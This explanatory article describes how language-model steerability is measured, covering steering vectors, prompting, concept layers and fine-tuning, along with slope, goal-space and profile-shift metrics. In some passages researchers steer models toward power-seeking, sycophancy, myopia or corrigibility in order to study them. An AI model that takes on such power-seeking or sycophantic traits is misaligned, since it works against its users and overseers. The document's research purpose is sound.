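# How the steerability of language models is measured and compared across methods

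## What does steering a language model involve?

Steering a language model means deliberately changing how it behaves, for example to make its answers more polite, keep them on a topic or stop it from flattering the user. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which describes IBM's steering software toolkit, defines steering as any lightweight, deliberate control of a model's behaviour. Steerability is how far, and how reliably, someone can move that behaviour toward a chosen target. The target attribute is the property they want to produce or suppress, such as formality, a topic or refusal.

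Steering methods act on different parts of the model, so it helps to know the parts first.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

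A language model turns input into output through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens (attention) and partly by a calculation on the token's own list. The list that represents a token at a given layer is called its activation, or "hidden state" in some papers. The weights are the numbers that define these calculations. They are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards, whereas the model computes new activations for each text.

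After its last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose an email can open only with "Hey" or "Dear", with logits of 2 and 1. Softmax gives "Hey" a probability of 73 per cent and "Dear" 27 per cent. Adding 2 to the logit of "Dear" swaps the percentages. Nearly every steering method ultimately works by shifting these probabilities.

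### An example: more formal, same content

Steering a language model could mean, for example, making its answers more formal without changing their content. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, using UniAR, a model with 8 billion weights that produces both text and images. They asked it for an email inviting a friend to dinner. The email opened with "Hey" when they steered UniAR toward colloquial language, but when they steered it the other way, it opened with "Dear" and went on "I am writing to extend a warm invitation". Across twenty prompts for messages to a friend, the steering vector reduced the number of contractions from 49 to 0.

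The same push had little effect on a description of a bowl of fruit, where the register can't vary much. Harder pushes also changed the content. For example, an apology for a noisy party now included the claim that the noise was not the writer's fault. If the aim was to leave the content unchanged, the steering failed, even if the prose was formal.

### The four families of method

Prompting steers a model by changing its input. For example, a user can write "Reply in formal English" before a request, and attention lets every later token draw on the activations of that instruction. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a second language model write a prompt for each target and placed it before the request. Prompting needs no training, but Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations* that results depend on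 phrasing and on the order of any examples.

Steering vectors change the activations while the model runs. The basic operation is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is an activation and v is the steering vector, which has the same dimension as h. The steering factor α sets how strongly v is applied, and its sign sets whether the activation moves along v or in the opposite direction. The person steering the model also chooses the layer and the tokens at which to add the vector. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the original model is restored when the vector is no longer added.

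The simplest common way to find v is the difference in means. Researchers collect examples that have the target attribute and examples that lack it, run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

In a toy model, each activation might have two numbers. If formal sentences average (4, 5) and colloquial ones (1, 1), then v is (3, 4). Many researchers divide v by its length, here 5, so that α alone sets the size of the change. This gives (0.6, 0.8). With α = 10, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (8, 10), and with α = −10 it becomes (−4, −6).

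UniAR's activations have 4,096 numbers. Zeng and colleagues built their vectors from 100 pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". The pairing matters because any other difference between the two groups also ends up in v. If the formal examples were longer, v would also push the model toward longer text.

According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), the term "steering vector" originally meant a vector that, when added, made the model produce one exact sequence of text while always choosing the most probable token. The term now covers any direction that shifts behaviour.

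Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another source of v. An SAE is a network trained to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and an automated pipeline usually adds a description afterwards. To steer, Wu and colleagues picked the feature whose description matched the target and added its direction with the same formula. Because the SAE already supplies the directions, nobody has to collect labelled examples for each target. However, Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions often cover individual tokens and miss higher-level abstractions, so they may miss a target like formality.

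Concept layers let people steer a model by changing the values of named units. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a layer to the open model Llama3-8B whose units stand for labels such as sport or business news. A separate block of unnamed units carries the other information needed to write a sentence. To make the model write about sport, they set the sport unit to 100 and the other named units to 0. They also trained the unnamed units to carry no information about the labels, because otherwise the final layer could rely on those units and the named ones would have little effect.

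Some concept layers are added to a model after it has been trained. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes one such layer and gives the example of turning down a "Politics" unit in a model used to assess credit applications.

The largest recent example is Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained on a library of over 33,000 concepts in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They steer it by adding a concept's direction to the activations, which is the same arithmetic as h + αv for steering vectors. In Steerling-8B, however, v is one of the model's own weights, learned in training and used in every prediction, whereas the difference in means is an estimate made after training.

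Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In the simplest form, developers continue training the model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as formal replies. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer numbers by freezing the original weights and learning a correction built from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8 (the shorter side of each thin matrix), it trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model toward answers with a high predicted reward. Ostermann and colleagues describe the changes from fine-tuning as often global, affecting behaviour well beyond the target.

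These four families don't cover every method, and Miehling and colleagues have a separate class for those that alter how the program picks tokens. The families also aren't sharply distinct. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), a small change to the weights is equivalent, to a first approximation, to a change in activations. Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved a similar result for prompts in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Under simplifying assumptions, editing the activation of one existing token can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on a single attention head (one of the units that carry out attention). Methods in different families therefore intervene in different places, but their effects may not differ in kind.

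### Access and strength

The families differ a great deal in what they demand of the person steering.

| Family | What changes | Access needed | Continuous strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input | Ability to send text | No, only through wording |
| Steering vectors | Activations during the run | The running model's internals | Yes, through α |
| Concept layers | The value of a named unit | A model that has such a layer | Yes, through the unit's value |
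| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, training data and computing power | Not normally, once training ends |

A user of a commercial chatbot usually has only the option in the first row. Zhengxuan Wu calculated in the blog post *On representation steering* (2025) that a steering prompt of 400 tokens adds well under 1 per cent to the computation once the whole text reaches a few thousand tokens, so saving computation is a poor reason to prefer a vector to a prompt.

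The last column needs some qualification. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit way to adjust strength continuously. A user can write "slightly formal" or "extremely formal", but nothing defines how much more formal the second is.

Classifier-free guidance, which *DIAL* (2026) uses to train a steering method, makes the strength of an instruction adjustable. It computes the next-token probabilities with and without the instruction, then combines the two. Suppose "Dear" has a probability of 27 per cent without the instruction and 73 per cent with it. Half strength gives 50 per cent, full strength gives the same 73 per cent as ordinary prompting, and double strength gives 95 per cent. The method requires two passes through the model for every token and access to the probabilities.

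Fine-tuning can in principle also be varied, by setting the weights between their original and tuned values, although Wu and colleagues treated it as having no factor to vary. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) belongs to this line of work.

For steering vectors, the number α varies smoothly, but the behaviour may not change smoothly with it. One reason, according to *DIAL*, is that the examples used to build a typical vector either show the behaviour or don't, with nothing in between, so doubling α doesn't reliably double the formality and may just damage the text.

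Factors from different papers are also in different units. Zeng and colleagues multiply α by a vector of length 1, while Wu and colleagues first scale their factor by the largest activation they recorded for the concept. Madsen and colleagues calibrate each concept separately so that its largest effect on any logit equals a fixed amount. If that amount is 5, a direction that raises any logit by at most 0.5 per unit of strength gets a strength of 10, and one that raises any logit by at most 2 gets 2.5. A test's operating point is the factor and settings it uses. A method that looks good at one operating point can look useless at another.

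### A steerable model or an effective method?

Every measurement of steering compares the steered model with an unsteered baseline, which is the same model given the same inputs without steering. If a model answers formally 70 times in 100 without steering and 80 times in 100 with it, steering has increased the rate of formal answers by 10 percentage points.

Miehling and colleagues compare a steered model with an unsteered baseline, using a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They gave a Llama 2 chat model a prompt in which a researcher states her view and asks whether the model agrees with a related claim. The unsteered model agreed with her. When they applied the vector at layer 15 with a factor of −10, the model disclaimed any personal opinion and described a lack of consensus. Without the baseline, this second answer would be weak evidence that the vector had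 an effect, since the model might well have responded that way anyway.

In much of the literature, "steerability" sometimes means a property of a model and sometimes the success of a method. We can't separate the two from a single score, even with a baseline. Suppose a steering vector raises the share of formal answers from 20 to 80 per cent in one model and from 20 to 40 per cent in another. The second model may be harder to steer, or the vector may suit it poorly.

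Zeng and colleagues report a case where the second explanation looks right. They applied the same steering method to three models that each use one set of weights to generate both text and images. Vectors taken from images steered UniAR's images well, scoring 0.83 at the middle layers, on a scale where 1 would mean that a judge recognised the target in every output at every strength. Emu3.5 and Liquid scored only 0.44 and 0.43. But vectors taken from text steered these two models' images better, scoring on average 1.10 and 1.20 times as high as the image vectors. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the image vectors were weak. A low score with one method is therefore only a lower limit on how well a model can be steered.

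*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which the dataset used to build a steering vector often explained its success better than the choice of model did. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a classifier to predict whether steering will take effect in a single generation, based on activations from the first few steps of that generation. The classifier scores about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts absent from its training.

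Comparing methods therefore requires keeping the model, targets and prompts the same, as Yang and colleagues do for 23 methods on each of two models. It makes more sense to compare models by trying several methods on each and looking at the best result.

### Choosing something to measure

Formality can't be measured directly, so researchers have to operationalize it, which means choosing a measurable stand-in. One option is the number of contractions. This is easy to count exactly, but a rude email scores as perfectly formal if it has no contractions or is written in German.

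Most studies score the output with a more flexible method, such as an attribute classifier, which is a separate model trained to recognise the target attribute, or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade the text. Human ratings come closer to what people mean by "formal", but they are slow to collect, so researchers often use them to check the automatic score. Zeng and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three reviewers on 320 pairs of outputs and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

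Other measures are taken before the model writes anything. One is the probability of particular next tokens, which can show an effect that barely appears in the generated text. Zeng and colleagues derived a vector for camera height from images and applied it while UniAR completed "The shot was taken from". The probability of "below" rose from 3.7 to 12.8 per cent, but neither "below" nor "above" became the most likely next word at any steering strength, and free text barely changed.

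Internal readings measure the model's activations rather than its output. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from the activations. Madsen and colleagues warn that a probe can find information the model doesn't use.

Content needs a separate proxy measure, such as whether the rewrite keeps the date, the place and the apology. The party apology that denied any blame could still have received a perfect score for contractions.

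## What do researchers mean by steerability?

Researchers who agree on a proxy for formality can still report different levels of steerability, because they may calculate different things from it. They might measure how fast formality rises as they steer harder, how close the text comes to the level the user wanted, or how far the model has moved from its normal behaviour. Each of these measures has a formal definition in the literature, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

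### The slope of a propensity curve

For steering vectors, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, defined steerability as a slope. Their tests are multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. Propensity is a number for how inclined the model is to show the behaviour on a given question. Here it is the difference between the logits of the two answer tokens:

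m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

The logits in the earlier email example are 2 and 1, so m is 1. When m is 0, the two answers are equally likely.

Earlier work on this kind of test used the probability of the target answer. Tan and colleagues preferred the logit difference, m, because they expected it to change more linearly with the model's activations. The probability changes less near 0 and 100 per cent, so adding 1 to m raises it from 50 to 73 per cent, but from 95 to only 98.

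They then apply the steering vector with seven factors, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and average the propensity over all the test questions at each factor. Plotting these averages against the factor gives a propensity curve. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that fits the curve best by least squares. Because the seven factors are symmetrical around zero, the formula is short:

s = Σ λm̄(λ) / Σ λ²

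Here λ is the steering factor, m̄(λ) is the mean propensity at that factor, and the denominator is always 7. Suppose the mean propensity is −0.75 at the lowest factor and rises by 0.25 at each step, ending at 0.75. The numerator is then 3.5 and the slope is 0.5, so increasing the steering factor by 1 raises the mean logit difference by 0.5. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

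Researchers still use this score. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* applies it to six models and 38 datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) keeps the same seven factors but separately counts anti-steerable inputs, because an average slope can hide them. On these inputs, steering moves the model away from the target.

The slope's units depend on the measure of propensity. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) replaced the logit difference with an LLM judge's score for open-ended answers when they tested *SYNC*, their method for steering several traits at once. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B toward four risky traits together, the slope for power-seeking was 0.365 with *SYNC* and 0.026 with a method that averages the four vectors. These two slopes can be compared with each other but not with a slope from Tan and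 colleagues, because a point on a judge's scale has no fixed value in logits.

A longer vector can have a steeper slope without pointing in a better direction, so Wicaksana and colleagues rescaled one set of vectors to match the lengths of the other.

### Distance from a target

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a request as a specific point the output should reach, because someone who wants a text to be slightly harder to read wants the change to stop somewhere, and probably wants the rest of the text left alone. Under the slope definition, by contrast, more movement is always better.

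They describe each text by its position on several attributes, which together form a "goal-space". Their main test uses four, all calculated by fixed rules:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs from the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word.
- Formality is the Heylighen-Dewaele score. It rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
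- Lexical diversity reflects how long a text can go on before its words become repetitive.
- Length is based on the number of words.

Chang and colleagues rescale each attribute so that the middle 95 per cent of a collection of 8,303 texts falls between 0 and 1. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9, so a step of 0.1 is about one school grade.

Call the source text's position z₀, the requested position z* and the position of the model's output ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between what the user wanted and what the model wrote:

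steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

Chang and colleagues call the average of this error "steerability", although a lower number is better. They also split it in two, using the line from the source to the target as the requested direction:

miscalibration = (size of the error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (size of the error at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the change the user requested. Orthogonality is the amount of unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved. The best possible value for both is 0.

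Suppose a source text scores 0.4 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.7, from about grade 7 to grade 10, with formality unchanged. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 on both. It is 0.1 too low on difficulty and 0.2 too high on formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Miscalibration is the shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change, or 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. Orthogonality is the unrequested change in formality divided by the total distance the text moved. The text moved 0.2 on each attribute, a total distance of 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71.

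A yes/no check for "harder to read" would record this rewrite as a success. The table compares it with three other possible outputs.

| Output | What the model did | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality | Harder to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | Made it harder and more formal | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 | Yes |
| (0.5, 0.4) | Made a third of the requested change | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes |
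| (1.0, 0.4) | Made twice the requested change | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| (0.4, 0.4) | Copied the source | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | No |

The overshoot at (1.0, 0.4) ranks first when outputs are scored by how much they change reading difficulty, which is what a slope would measure. When they are scored by steering error, the timid rewrite ranks first and the overshoot ties for last with the unchanged copy. Even together, Chang and colleagues' three scores can't distinguish the overshoot from the copy, because they measure the size of a miss but not whether the output went too far or not far enough.

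### How close models come to their targets

Chang and colleagues' main test pairs each of 64 source texts with 32 targets, for a total of 2,048 requests. The sources come from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television. Each target differs from its source by 0.1 to 0.7 on three of the four attributes and matches it on the fourth. Chang and colleagues spread their targets evenly over the goal-space because ordinary chat logs contain many requests to make a text longer and more formal but few to make it shorter and more formal.

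A template turns each target into a prompt, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Since nobody could infer an exact number from these words, Chang and colleagues sort both targets and outputs into the same broad bands before scoring. Their reported results are therefore coarser than the worked example.

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the level of each attribute at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. None of the models is newer than 2025, so these figures are better evidence about the measure than about current systems.

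The errors were more in the direction of the changes than in their size. Going from 8 to 70 billion weights in the Llama 3.1 family reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455 but barely affected orthogonality, and even Llama-3.3-70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so 0.718 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

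Some of this happens because certain attributes tend to change together. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B usually made it more formal as well. Its median error was 0.404 on requests to change difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 on requests to change them in opposite directions. The formulas don't require this link, because a writer can raise formality by using more nouns and keep the text easy to read by using short sentences.

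Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B.

Better prompts mostly helped the model make changes of the right size. The default prompt told the model to change nothing else. Dropping that line and adding concrete advice, such as combining short sentences, reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt, even those that forbade other changes.

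Best-of-N sampling means generating N rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the 8-billion-weight model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. So the small model could produce good rewrites, though it rarely did on its first attempt. But each doubling of N reduced the median error by at most 0.031. The method also selects rewrites with the same formulas that grade them, which favours text that happens to suit those formulas.

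The last remedy was reinforcement learning, with the steering error as a penalty. Chang and colleagues simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and asked for a change in only one of them. They tested the trained model on 1,024 requests with new source texts, and also tried rewarding it for just one part of the score. The figures are means, so they aren't comparable with the medians above.

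| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error brought the model much closer to its targets, and did better than picking the best of 128 attempts. Yet orthogonality rose (worsened) slightly, probably because the untrained model had often copied its input. In 135 of the 1,024 cases, or 13.2 per cent, it had returned the source text unchanged. A copy gets a perfect orthogonality score because it contains no unrequested changes, as in the last row of the earlier table. The trained model stopped copying. Orthogonality means little by itself, since the model that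 Chang and colleagues trained on orthogonality alone has by far the best orthogonality but a larger steering error than the model had before training.

Before training, mean orthogonality was 0.114 higher for requests to move the two attributes in opposite directions than for requests to move them together. Training reduced this gap to 0.005, mainly because the score for matching requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for opposite requests only went from 0.330 to 0.317. The smaller gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for Chang and colleagues' interpretation that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently.

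The formulas also only roughly measure what readers notice. In one example, the trained model made a text less formal by adding adverbs and interjections, turning "thrust into the limelight" into "totally getting roasted". Formality fell as requested, but the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, although few readers would find the slangy version harder to read. When Chang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare originals with rewrites, it agreed with the formality formula 73 per cent of the time. It agreed with even the length formula only 84 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the judge.

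### The shift in a behaviour profile

Many kinds of behaviour, such as agreeableness, have no obvious target point. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how far prompts can move a model from its baseline. This definition of steerability predates the IBM toolkit paper, which Miehling also led.

They use statements written for 32 persona dimensions, such as agreeableness, risk-seeking and political conservatism. To make a model less agreeable, they put one or more disagreeable statements into its system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) and present them as principles it follows. They then show the model a different statement from the same dimension and ask whether it would say this. Whichever of "yes" or "no" has the higher probability is taken as its answer. Accepting an agreeable statement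 or rejecting a disagreeable one counts as a positive answer.

The model's profile on that dimension combines its answers to many such questions into a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that represents how likely the model is to answer in the positive direction. Each positive answer shifts the curve toward 1, and each negative answer toward 0. An answer counts for more if the statement clearly belongs to one side of the dimension.

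Miehling and colleagues compare the baseline profile p and the steered profile pₖ, where k is the number of statements in the prompt, with two imaginary extremes. In p̂⁺ every answer is positive, and in p̂⁻ every answer is negative. The index for steering in the positive direction is:

γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far. The numerator is how much closer steering has brought the model to the positive extreme, and the denominator is the distance between the two extremes. γ⁻ measures the same thing for the negative direction. For narrow profiles, W is close to the difference between their centres, so if steering moves a model's centre from 0.60 to 0.75, γ⁺ is about 0.15. Either index is negative if the model moves the wrong way.

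Miehling and colleagues tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. With a single statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had an average steerability index of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative direction, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 for IBM's Granite-7B. Adding more statements usually increased the effect, but it levelled off early in the stronger models and sometimes shrank in Phi-3-medium as the prompt grew longer.

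This asymmetry is one of their main findings, and they argue that it will make it hard for one model to represent a wide range of people. They distinguish two causes, a skewed baseline and a resistance to moving in some directions. The index makes these hard to tell apart because it divides by the full range instead of the room left. Llama-3-8B starts at 0.98 on agreeableness, so even perfect steering could raise its positive index to only about 0.02. Its baselines on the 32 dimensions average 0.75, which leaves three times as much room below as above, while the two average indices differ by a factor of only 2.5. The average indices cover only some of the dimensions, so the comparison is rough, but lack of room could explain most of the asymmetry without any resistance.

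Another way to handle a skewed baseline is to measure changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. For a choice between two tokens, the log-odds equal Tan and colleagues' logit difference. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes a model that favours the young over the old by 60 per cent to 40. A prompt that pushes it toward the young makes this 80 to 20, a change in log-odds of 0.98. A prompt that pushes it toward the old makes it 55 to 45, a change of 0.20. This difference in the model's response to the two prompts could not have been predicted from its mild baseline preference.

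Whether a model seems easier to steer in one direction than the other can depend on the scale used. Suppose a model gives positive answers 90 per cent of the time, and steering can raise this to 99 per cent or lower it to 50 per cent. On Miehling and colleagues' index, the model is more than four times as steerable downward as upward (about 0.40 against 0.09). In log-odds, it is slightly more steerable upward (2.4 against 2.2).

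### What the definitions leave out

Curves with different shapes can have the same slope. The steady climb from −0.75 to 0.75 described earlier had a slope of 0.5. A vector would also have a slope of 0.5 if it had no effect at the three negative factors or at zero, then produced mean propensities of 1, 1.5 and 1 at the three positive ones. But this second vector works in only one direction, and its effect weakens at the highest factor.

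Real curves can bend more sharply than this. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured responses over wide ranges of steering factors in chat and in agent settings, where the model uses tools to work through a task. In one agent test with OLMo-2-7B, the effect rose to 0.995 out of 1 at a factor of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, after the output had become incoherent. In all five cases suitable for the comparison, the same vector had a larger effect in the agent setting than in chat at some factors and a smaller one at others. So even a slope fitted over a fixed range of factors may not hold elsewhere on the curve. Pinto suggests also reporting the factor that produces half of the maximum effect. Gemma-3-12B reached this point in the agent setting at 62 per cent of the factor it needed in chat.

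A slope measured on multiple-choice questions also doesn't capture text quality, because the model never writes any text. A vector that makes the model choose the formal answer might make its emails unreadable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* acknowledges this limitation.

Goal-space scores include side effects, but only on attributes that someone chose in advance. A rewrite can hit its targets for difficulty, formality, diversity and length and still get the facts wrong or be about something else. To catch unrelated rewrites, Chang and colleagues had an LLM judge flag them and then checked the flagged cases by hand. The distance also treats a miss of 0.2 on formality as equal to a miss of 0.2 on length (about 290 words), although users may not consider the two equally bad.

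Miehling and colleagues can't detect side effects on other dimensions, because each statement in their data is labeled for only one. If a prompt makes a model less agreeable and also less honest, the agreeableness index reflects only the first change. Yes/no answers may also differ from what the model would write freely. Llama-3-8B's baseline of 0.98 suggests a very agreeable character, but when Miehling and colleagues asked it whether it often starts arguments, it replied that it is an AI assistant and has no personal interactions. After one statement about ignoring other people's needs, it answered "Yeah! I love to stir the pot". That fits the large negative index, but it is one example, not a systematic check.

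A low score on any of these measures also doesn't show whether the model can't produce the requested output or just seldom does. Best-of-N sampling partly answers this. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal approach from control theory, the mathematics of directing systems such as robots. An output value is reachable from a given opening prompt if some sequence of further inputs leads to it. A model is controllable over a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening prompt. Calibration, meaning whether the output follows the setting of the control, is a separate question.

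They estimate the reachable values by sampling. Suppose formality has ten bands, and a band counts as reachable if at least 5 per cent of the sampled inputs lead to it. By their formula, 104 samples from one opening prompt are enough to be 95 per cent confident of having seen every such band. The models they tested were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of input they sampled, so a cleverer prompt might still reach a missing band. Only tests with people can show whether ordinary users would find that prompt.

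A more basic problem with using the slope to compare methods is that it needs a factor that can vary continuously, so it can rank two steering vectors but can't compare either one with a prompt. Goal-space error and the profile index don't have this restriction, since both depend only on what the model does before and after steering. Some researchers also use "steerability" for a simpler measure, a count of successes. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), for instance, counts an attempt to induce a behaviour as successful if the response shows the behaviour and remains coherent.

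## How is success scored from the model's outputs?

Researchers decide whether an output counts as a success using multiple-choice answers, word counts, attribute classifiers or LLM judges. The scoring method can change the conclusion, because a steering vector that works well on one of these tests may do little on another.

### Multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice tests like those of Tan and colleagues measure how steering shifts the model's preference between two answers, usually labelled A and B. These tests take little compute, and nobody has to interpret the output.

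These tests rely on the assumption that a vector that changes the answer letter will also change what the model writes. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) was an early critique of this assumption. The researchers studied contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common method that calculates the difference in mean activations between multiple-choice prompts ending in the answer that shows the behaviour and prompts ending in the other answer. They used CAA to make Llama 2 7B Chat more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept changes to itself, and asked whether it would authorise a change to its programming that made its tone more formal. When the question came with two options, the steered model chose to authorise the change. Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

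That is a single example, but later studies found similar gaps. They also found that a vector can partly encode the answer letter instead of the behaviour, which may explain the gaps. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built CAA vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed what the letters meant and applied the same vectors.

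With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. After Gao and colleagues reassigned the letters so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still favoured the old target letter by 3.00, but the preference for the answer with the right meaning fell by 0.33. When they replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z, a vector that had favoured C tended to favour Z. But on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the vectors mostly favoured the right meaning rather than the old letter.

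*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) randomly places the correct answers under A or B, both when building its vectors and when testing them, and averages the results over three random assignments. This should mostly cancel out any bias towards one letter, but it doesn't show that the vector would change a written answer.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares the two formats for three behaviours. For sycophancy, the effect carried over to written answers, where the mean score was 2.29 without steering, 2.77 with steering toward sycophancy and 1.35 with steering away from it. For refusal, steering away worked, but steering toward refusal slightly lowered the score, from 2.62 to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, which may mean that the vector damages the answers rather than controlling hallucination.

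Written answers also revealed failures that a single-letter answer can't show. In 12 of 288 matched sets, at least one answer never ended. The researchers removed these sets before grading, so the mean scores leave out some of the worst results.

The format may also affect which method looks better. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary straight-line steering with a method that moves activations along a curve. On multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, the curved method raised the probability of the target answer in Llama-3.2-1B by 47 percentage points and the straight one by 16. But when an LLM judge graded the same model's free text for rudeness, the curved method gained 26 points out of 100 and the straight one 86. The two formats were used to test different behaviours, so the results can't separate the effect of format from that of behaviour.

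### The likelihood of written answers

Pres and colleagues proposed four requirements for a better test. It should use contexts similar to those the model will be used in, which usually means having the model write open-ended text. It should take into account how probable different outputs are, not just which one the model produced. Its scores should be comparable across behaviours, and it should compare the steered model with an informative baseline.

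Their example for the second requirement is an attempt to make the model myopic, so that it prefers rewards now to better ones later. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter option", the better car in a year, so judging by the text alone, steering had failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39 per cent, so the model could easily have given the myopic answer on another run. Together, "immediate", "shorter" and "short" came to 55 per cent, although none of them was among the unsteered model's ten most likely words.

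To measure such changes, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one matching the target behaviour and one opposing it. They calculated how likely the model was to produce each continuation, with and without steering. This requires no sampling, because the likelihood of a fixed text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a two-token continuation with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.2.

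They take the logarithms of these likelihoods, put different behaviours on a common scale, and report the average rise for matching continuations and the average fall for opposing ones. Positive numbers are good in both cases. They calculate both averages first for the hardest quarter of the examples, where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the target behaviour, because examples in which the model already behaved as desired would dilute the result.

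| Method and target | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, more truthful | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more corrigible | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, more myopic | −0.02 | 0.05 |

ITI, or inference-time intervention, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in a direction associated with truthful answers. It made truthful continuations more likely and false ones less likely by equal amounts, as a steering method should. The myopia vector made both desired and undesired continuations less likely, but the gap between them widened by 0.03. If Pres and colleagues had reported only that gap, which is what the logit difference measures for multiple-choice answers, the vector would have seemed to work.

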